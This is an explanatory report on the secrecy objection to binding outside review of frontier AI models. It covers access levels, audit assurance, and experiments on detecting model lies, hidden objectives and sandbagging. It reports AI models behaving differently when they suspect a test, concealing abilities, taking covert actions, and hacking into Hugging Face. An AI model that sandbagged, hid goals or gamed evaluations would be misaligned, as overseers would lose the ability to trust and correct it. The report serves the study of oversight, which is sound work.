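# Confidentiality and security objections to binding external review of frontier AI models

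## What binding review is and why secrecy is raised against it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, known as developers, build these models.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model tends to give the answers the developer wants. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and uses them to do arithmetic on whatever the user has typed. Anyone who copies the file and has enough of the right chips can run the model too. Customers of the leading American developers normally don't get the file. They send questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can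 filter inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

In September 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If METR had concluded that the safeguards against misuse were too weak, Anthropic could have strengthened them, disputed the finding, or released the model on schedule anyway. METR's work was advisory review, meaning outside review whose findings the developer may disregard.

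Under binding review, a developer must follow an outside body's decision. The developer might need the body's approval for each release, or the body might have the right to delay a release for a set time or to veto it. This power could also cover steps before release, such as using a new model inside the company. Whether or not the review is binding, a reviewer is any outside person or body that examines a model or a developer's safety decision.

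The secrecy objection to binding review is that the reviewer would have to see material that would do damage if it leaked. Critics can also attack review as slow, unskilled or open to political abuse, but the secrecy objection would apply even to a fast, expert and honest reviewer.

### The objection in premises

Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. A sound decision about a frontier model requires deep access to the model and to the company's non-public information.
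2. Deep access raises the chance of theft or leaks.
3. Decision power makes this worse, since the developer can no longer choose the reviewer or refuse a request.
4. The harm this adds is greater than the benefit of the review.

Much of the support for the premise about access comes from people who want more outside review. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and how a company allocates its computing power. They argue that public information cannot settle whether a company's safety claims are true. Critics of binding review can accept this argument. How much of that access a particular decision requires is disputed, and the answer greatly affects the rest of the argument.

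Some direct evidence supports the premise about theft. In August 2026 METR disclosed that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole an API key, the password a program uses to call a model. The loss was small because the key was for models already open to the public, but evaluators are evidently targets. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, adds that evaluators working inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls.

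Only the premise about decision power is specific to binding review. An advisory reviewer sees what the developer agrees to show. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards let three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, spend six days on its premises, and METR published their report. According to the research digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose during training. An investigator with the power to delay OpenAI's next release could have insisted on examining that. But many of a developer's most valuable methods are training methods, so both critics and supporters of binding review can cite this case.

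The last premise is a comparison, and it is easy to skip. Let Δp be the rise in the probability of losing a secret, H the harm from losing it, and B the expected harm that the review prevents, less its other costs. The objection succeeds if

Δp × H > B,

with the left side added up over every kind of secret at stake. Showing that Δp is above zero does not get a critic there. If a reviewer would almost never change a decision, B is tiny and a small risk of leaks is enough to sink the proposal. If the reviewer would now and then stop a release that would have caused a disaster, a developer would have to show a large Δp or a very large H.

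### Three kinds of secret

H differs a great deal from one secret to another, and so does the access that puts the secret at risk.

Weights are the most dangerous single thing to lose. A thief gets the model's full capability without the developer's filters and account bans, and can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot get the copy back, and the people harmed may have no connection to the company. Yet the premise about access is weakest for weights, because a reviewer can question a model, and even run some operations on its internals, without holding the file. Developers rarely hand it over. The digest cites a technical report by Andrew Trask and colleagues, who know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator readable frontier weights so that the evaluator could keep its test questions private.

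A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A leak first harms the owner, because rivals save months of work and the cost of failed experiments. It may also cause wider harm if it speeds up a race between developers or helps a hostile state, but that harm is indirect and hard to estimate.

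Trade secrets also leak differently from model weights. Weights fill a huge file, and a company can watch for files that size leaving its network, but a training method may fit into one sentence, which a reviewer who has understood it will remember. This is why a developer cares so much about who the reviewer is and where that person works next.

The same concern governs what reviewers may publish. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company described its aim as protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff had already seen the evidence, so the redactions withheld it from the report's readers, not from the reviewers.

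Hazardous evaluation details are test questions, transcripts and methods that could themselves help someone cause serious harm. Examples include a transcript in which a model, with its safeguards switched off for the test, explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a list of phrasings that get past a model's filters. If such material leaks, the company loses little money and the public bears nearly all of the risk. Someone who steals it needs no chips or AI expertise to use it. A developer can patch a filter within days, but a leaked laboratory method stays dangerous because it has no such fix.

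Some of these details belong to the reviewer, who may fear that they will leak to the developer. A private set of test questions loses its value once a developer has seen it and can train on it, and evaluators who test a model over the developer's ordinary connection send the developer their questions in readable form.

### How far outside power reaches at the end of 2026

The outsiders with the deepest ongoing access to a frontier developer have no vote on its releases. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

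Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Embedded evaluators are meant to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic pays for the work itself, and Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

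METR followed on 15 October. Six of its employees use company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic still makes the decisions about its models, and it wrote in the Accenture announcement that their safety "remains our responsibility".

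*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before METR's staff had moved in, answers no, on the grounds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The comparison with banks is weak on this point because a bank supervisor works for a state that can give the bank orders. The terms of METR's work have so far moved in METR's favour. Anthropic still had the right to veto publication of a review of its August risk report, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed. But Anthropic itself gave up the veto, and no law stops it from asking for one again.

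OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

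Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board's review would be advisory, not binding, unless it could hold up a release.

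The nearest case to binding review came in June 2026. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took both models off the market. The models became available after officials worked with the company to strengthen security. The case resembles binding review because an outside body stopped the distribution of a frontier model and the developer could not simply overrule it. But it is a poor template for review, because export law exists to control where goods and technology go, and it gave Anthropic no agreed safety test to pass beforehand.

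The regular review process that the administration set up that summer is much weaker. An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to write a framework for government review of certain models, with a window of up to 30 days before public release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) describes the retreat from an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review with formal authority to evaluate. Officials finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Developers have cooperated nonetheless. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. After what happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, developers might well hesitate to decline.

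In the European Union, signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, and the evaluators do not decide whether a model is released. The Code helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, which gives the European Commission a stronger power. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. This power does not require developers to obtain approval before each release.

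Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside examination. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that, from 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. It does not require them to get the auditor's permission to release a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill in the US House of Representatives and imposes no obligations.

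### Access and power come apart

Whoever designs a review can decide separately how much access reviewers get and how much power they have. METR's team at Anthropic has access like an employee's but no power over releases. The officials who restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did have power, and an export control binds a company whether or not the people who impose it have looked inside the model.

An argument that deep access is dangerous therefore applies equally to the advisory arrangements Anthropic has voluntarily entered into, so it is not yet an argument against binding review in particular. If Anthropic gave METR's six employees a veto over its next model and changed nothing else, including the rules about what may leave the building, nobody new would learn a secret. For a developer that already hosts embedded evaluators, the relevant Δp is the difference between binding and advisory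 review, which starts near zero if access stays the same. Δp is larger for a developer that currently admits no outside evaluators.

Giving a reviewer the power to block a release could increase how much a developer must disclose. A reviewer whose refusal costs a company months of sales will have to defend that refusal, possibly in court, and will want the original evidence on file. But if the developer must show that a release is safe, the reviewer can refuse because safety has not been shown, without demanding any particular document, and the developer can choose which secrets to reveal to win approval. Whether this reduces disclosure in practice is uncertain, since a company in a hurry may reveal a great deal.

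Binding review also makes the same access riskier. A developer that must accept whichever reviewer the state sends cannot turn away one with careless security or ties to a competitor, and a reviewer who can block a major release is more worth bribing or hacking than one who only writes reports. But a mandatory review can still leave the developer some choice. SB 315 requires an audit but lets the company commission the auditor. That eases the worry about unwanted outsiders but makes the auditor somewhat less independent. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for auditors so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable one.

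## Working out what a reviewer needs to see

The secrecy objection begins with the premise that a sound decision about a frontier model requires deep access. Nobody can test that premise until someone says which decision. Letting the public chat with a model raises different worries from letting it run unsupervised inside the company, and evidence that bears on one may be useless for the other. A designer can work backwards from the decision in four steps:

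1. Write down the decision: which version of the model, which use, and from what date.
2. List the claims that must be true for approval to be right.
3. Name the evidence that would settle each claim.
4. Find the least access that yields this evidence.

METR worked in roughly this way in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) set out Anthropic's claims one by one and then listed the evidence it had. One claim was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. People can argue about a claim that narrow and say what would change their minds, which they can't do with a claim as broad as "the model is safe".

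A developer sometimes has some choice over what to reveal, because one claim can replace another. If it shows that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it does not also have to show that its filters would block such help. It could instead concede that the model could help and rely on the filters, but then it must show that the weights are safe from theft, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

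A reviewer also needs less access to reject a model than to approve it. If the model writes a working attack on a power grid, one transcript is enough to show that it has the ability, and the reviewer can get that transcript over an ordinary connection. Showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because no finite set of questions covers everything a user might type. A binding reviewer can therefore start with limited access and ask for more only if the model passes.

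### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, a reviewer sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, or lets the reviewer fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). White-box access opens all of the internals. These include activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and gradients, which measure how a small change to any of the model's numbers would change the output.

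Charnock and colleagues then combine depth with information and time to make three access levels. Access Level 1 gives reviewers black-box access and minimal information for at least 20 business days. Even at this level, reviewers can question versions saved during training and a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches a model to refuse. They can also read the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes before it answers, and switch off the safety filters. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

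Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. It might suit a model with a large jump in capability. Access Level 3 adds full white-box access, complete internal test reports with transcripts, and the data used in safety training. Access at this level lasts more than 20 business days.

In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, one condition for Access Level 3 is that deployment decisions depend on the evaluation. Binding review meets that condition by definition, so the scheme seems to support the critics' premise about access. But they based it on the literature and conversations with experts, and they offer it as a suggestion. They reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, and that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.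 They judged Access Level 2 clearly feasible for developers.

Even Access Level 3 does not oblige a developer to hand over the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which reviewers can run any process on the weights but cannot copy them. They list the techniques that each kind of access permits, from simple test questions to fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal mechanisms. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights, so it permits no additional tests.

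OpenAI gave customers this kind of access when it let them fine-tune GPT-3.5 over the internet without giving them the file. However, some operations return enough information for a skilled person to reconstruct part of the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can contest an individual request and someone else rules on it.

### From claim to access

Applied to four claims that a release decision may rest on, the procedure gives these results:

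| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Least access that yields it | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | The best result that skilled testers can get when nothing makes the model refuse or hold back | Black-box access to a helpful-only version with filters off; fine-tuning if the model may be hiding ability | A copy of the weights; the developer's training methods |
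| Its safeguards hold | Results of determined attacks on the version customers will use | Black-box access to that version, plus the filters' scores and a description of how they work | Activations; most training data |
| It does not behave differently when tested | A comparison of its behaviour when it does and does not take the situation for a test | The raw chain of thought, and an interface for reading and altering activations | A copy of the weights; most training secrets |
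| The weights are well protected | Access logs, system settings, staff interviews and the results of simulated break-ins | Access to the relevant records, computers and staff | Any access to the model |

A reviewer has a few people and a few weeks, while there may be thousands of attackers, who can work on a released model for as long as they like. Inside information that real attackers don't get, such as a description of the filters, makes up for some of this difference. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked this way with Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that its evaluations benefited from in-depth access that included non-public tools and details of the safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies supplied filter designs, known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters gave to particular messages.

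Reviewers need to examine the claim about protecting the weights separately, because questioning a model cannot reveal who can copy its file. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may defend its public service well while leaving its training computers or weight storage exposed, and that an audit of the public service would miss this. They add that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Reviewers can examine this claim without access to the model, but a full account of how a company guards its weights, including the gaps, would be extremely useful to a thief.

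### How far the reviewer trusts the developer

The evidence in the table is reliable only if the developer is honest about it. A company could supply a weaker model for testing than the one it plans to release, or leave a training run out of its records. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Assurance level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss |
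|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
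| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

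At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use, but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at that point and AAL-4 infeasible, though either might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

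Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Even the highest figure is small compared with the revenue of the developers that the Illinois audit law covers. The shortage of auditors and the exposure of secrets are likely to be bigger problems than the fees.

Much of the extra access at the higher levels is used to check whether the company is telling the truth. Binding review gives a company a stronger motive to mislead, because its release depends on the verdict, and Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels may suit situations with strong incentives to cut corners. But a legislature that creates a binding reviewer can also make it a crime to lie to that reviewer. Financial regulators rely heavily on this threat, and it reduces how much a reviewer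 has to verify in person. Some spot checks are still necessary, because the threat won't deter a company that expects never to be caught.

### What deeper access adds

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box audits were not enough. As far as the public knew, most outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. They cannot study a model separately from its filters. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. And a language model's explanation of a decision often does not match how it made the decision.

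They illustrate what white-box access adds with the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for pandering, while a white-box tester can also check whether the model's activations encode the user's politics. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the activations, the tester has much stronger evidence that the model will not pander on that basis.

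Casper and colleagues based this argument on a survey of what auditors could do with more access. They did not measure how often more access led auditors to a better verdict. In the same year, Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because it tests the actual system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They left open when an auditor needs more.

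Outsiders do not always get even that minimum. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (25 November 2026) that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion could not query the main model involved. Their paper is the most direct attempt so far to measure the value of access.

#### The experiment

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to carry out one audit task. They then varied three resources together:

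- **Access (ℓ)** starts with the model's final answer, then adds its raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers. These are the stages of calculation between input and output, and the experiment opened them one at a time from the output end.
- **Data (n)** is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has.
- **Compute (p)** is the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

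They trained the probe 64 times for each combination, with different random starting points. Let P(ℓ, n, p) be the best audit quality they found for a combination. All the combinations with the same P form a level curve. If a curve joins a point with deep access and few queries to one with shallow access and many queries, the auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries. The auditor can't do this if adding queries leaves P unchanged.

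#### Fairness, manipulation and lies

In the fairness task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people:

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|,

where f(x) is the classifier's prediction for person x, a marks the person's group, and E is an average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends entirely on outputs. A reviewer checking this kind of claim should ask for more queries and leave the internals alone.

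The manipulation task assumed that a developer cheats by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one requested. The developer chooses that input so that the verdict flips but still looks plausible. The probe had to tell honest replies from swapped ones, using 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen swapped reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

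Given only the classifier's prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total, roughly 0.69, is well short of reliable, although the average includes probes with very little data. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

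This task is the closest to the threat a binding reviewer faces, and data cannot make up for a lack of access in it. But inspecting hidden layers is only one defence against swapped answers. A reviewer who can confirm which program is running, or who operates the model directly, has less need to detect a swap by inspecting those layers.

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training set, some instructions told the model to deceive, and a reply counted as a lie if the model then misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

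Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to any hidden layers, the probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

The value of access also depended on the model, so a regulator that based its access rule on Gemma would have set the wrong rule for Mistral. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral using only the text of the reply. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

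The probe performed much worse on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. These included a model denying that it knew something when the user stated a harmful purpose, and a model changing its usual answer under similar pressure. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the changed-answer lies it was near chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

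More access sometimes made the probe perform worse. On the changed-answer lies, its performance peaked when it had word probabilities and fell modestly once it also had hidden layers. More data also lowered the scores on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average at the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe was partly learning the traces of an instruction to lie, which are missing when a model lies for other reasons. A reviewer could therefore easily put too much faith in a lie detector that scores 0.99.

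#### How far the numbers carry

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers. The lie detection task used real language models, but with one main type of lie and ready-made transcripts. The audits were simulations with known correct answers, but a reviewer of a new model has no labelled set of its lies. Human auditors also follow up on odd replies, which the probes could not do. The level curves show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data, so they overstate performance. Other audit methods might do better with the same resources, and the experiment did not cover fine-tuning, training data or internal documents.

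A regulator should therefore not copy the exchange rates into a rule. The order of importance is more credible because outputs contain all the information about a fairness gap but none about whether a binary answer belongs to a different input. Goyal and colleagues found that some aspects of access can substitute for others to a limited extent on some tasks, although Charnock and colleagues had argued that they do not appear to.

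### Finding what a model hides

Experiments in which auditors search a model for something hidden are closer to a real investigation. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others reported in 2025. Auditors with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, but a team with only black-box access through an API did not. This is good evidence that access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but because the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell which they needed. This matters for secrecy because training data may hold trade secrets that the model's activations do not expose.

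A larger experiment suggests the opposite. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Success rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box method in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

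White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on a group of models that was relatively easy to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent doing the audits often underused a tool or could not pick out the useful part of what it returned. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model might get more from the tools. Still, a reviewer who lacks the skill to use white-box access takes on its risks for little benefit.

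In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. They found that auditors who could read the models' internals still misjudged most of the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer worked best. It brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some honest models, which made the sandbagging models harder to identify.

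That drawback matters less for a decision about dangerous capabilities, because the reviewer wants to know what the model can do after a little training, whether or not it was hiding the ability. Developers can also offer fine-tuning through an interface, so the most useful form of access in this study did not require a copy of the weights.

### When the model recognises the test

The strongest argument for examining a model's internals is that some models notice when they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (20 May 2026), which Apollo Research wrote with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators must now assume every model does so. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results on the test are weak evidence about its behaviour in use. Reading the chain of thought reveals this suspicion only when the model writes it down.

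Apollo's main figures come from an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. When they removed its reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3's belief that it was in a test affected its behaviour. The experiment required control over the model's written reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not give, but it did not require reading the model's activations.

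The case for activations rests more on Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found signs that it recognised a test without saying so in 6.5%. An evaluator who could see only the text would have missed most of those cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition, a technique called steering, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

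Apollo asks for outside evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. Where a developer uses steering in its own safety tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent method. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators would get whatever kind of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators do not need it. The rule would cover new techniques without a legislature having to name them. However, a developer that never looks inside its own model would not have to let outside evaluators do so.

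Apollo is itself an evaluator and would use the access it recommends, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also has first-hand experience of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies the evaluator as Apollo.

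More realistic tests can achieve some of the same results with less access. UK AISI improved the simulated workplace in which it tests models until the models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks run there from real use. When asked, though, the models could still identify the alignment tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that this may be unavoidable because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

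The results of steering are also hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, from one model to another. A reviewer who steers a model and sees it misbehave has reason to worry, but cannot assume that the model will behave the same way for customers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cautions that the detectors may be responding to the format of a prompt instead of the model's recognition of a test.

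Of the four claims in the first table, the one about behaviour under test best supports the premise about deep access. It supports giving a reviewer an interface to the model's reasoning and activations, but not handing over the weights, and it gives a reviewer little reason to learn the developer's training methods.

Even so, some reviews will end without an answer, and a binding scheme needs a rule for that. An advisory reviewer can report what it could not determine, but under binding review either the release waits or the reviewer approves something it could not check. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That rule does not cover a company that gives full access but whose model still gives contradictory results.

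## Estimating the risk that reviewers add

Giving one more person or computer access to a secret almost always raises the chance of losing it, so the second premise of the secrecy objection is true as stated. The size of the increase is harder to determine. A developer's own engineers can copy files, its contractors can lose passwords, and foreign intelligence services may attack it whether or not it admits reviewers. Δp covers only the risk that reviewers add to these existing risks.

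### The risk without reviewers

An employee committed one of the best-documented thefts of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

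A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

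Ding needed only the access that came with the job. Google had no control that stopped an employee from moving confidential pages to a personal account, or that detected the uploads during the eleven months they continued.

A more recent case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that had no security camera at the time. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that prosecutors have charged one of the company's engineers with planting it. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but a microphone in that room could pick up a trade secret short enough to state in one sentence.

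Outsiders can also take something of value without breaching security. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). The alleged technique was distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which anyone with a customer account can try.

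Developers also share access with business partners. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. The security executive David Lindner said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Ten reviewers with the same access would have enlarged that group by less than 1%. A developer that accepts this many commercial users can't easily argue that ten reviewers who can only query the model are too many, though it can still object to reviewers who want more access than the partners have.

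### Sorting the risks by type of access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce on the dangers of giving outsiders access to closed models. Its report, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sorts them into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation.
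- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards with crafted inputs and leaves the model unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through a human or technical error, with no attacker involved.
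- **Credential compromise:** an attacker uses a reviewer's stolen password or key.
- **Access persistence:** a reviewer's access stays open after the review ends, and someone exploits it.

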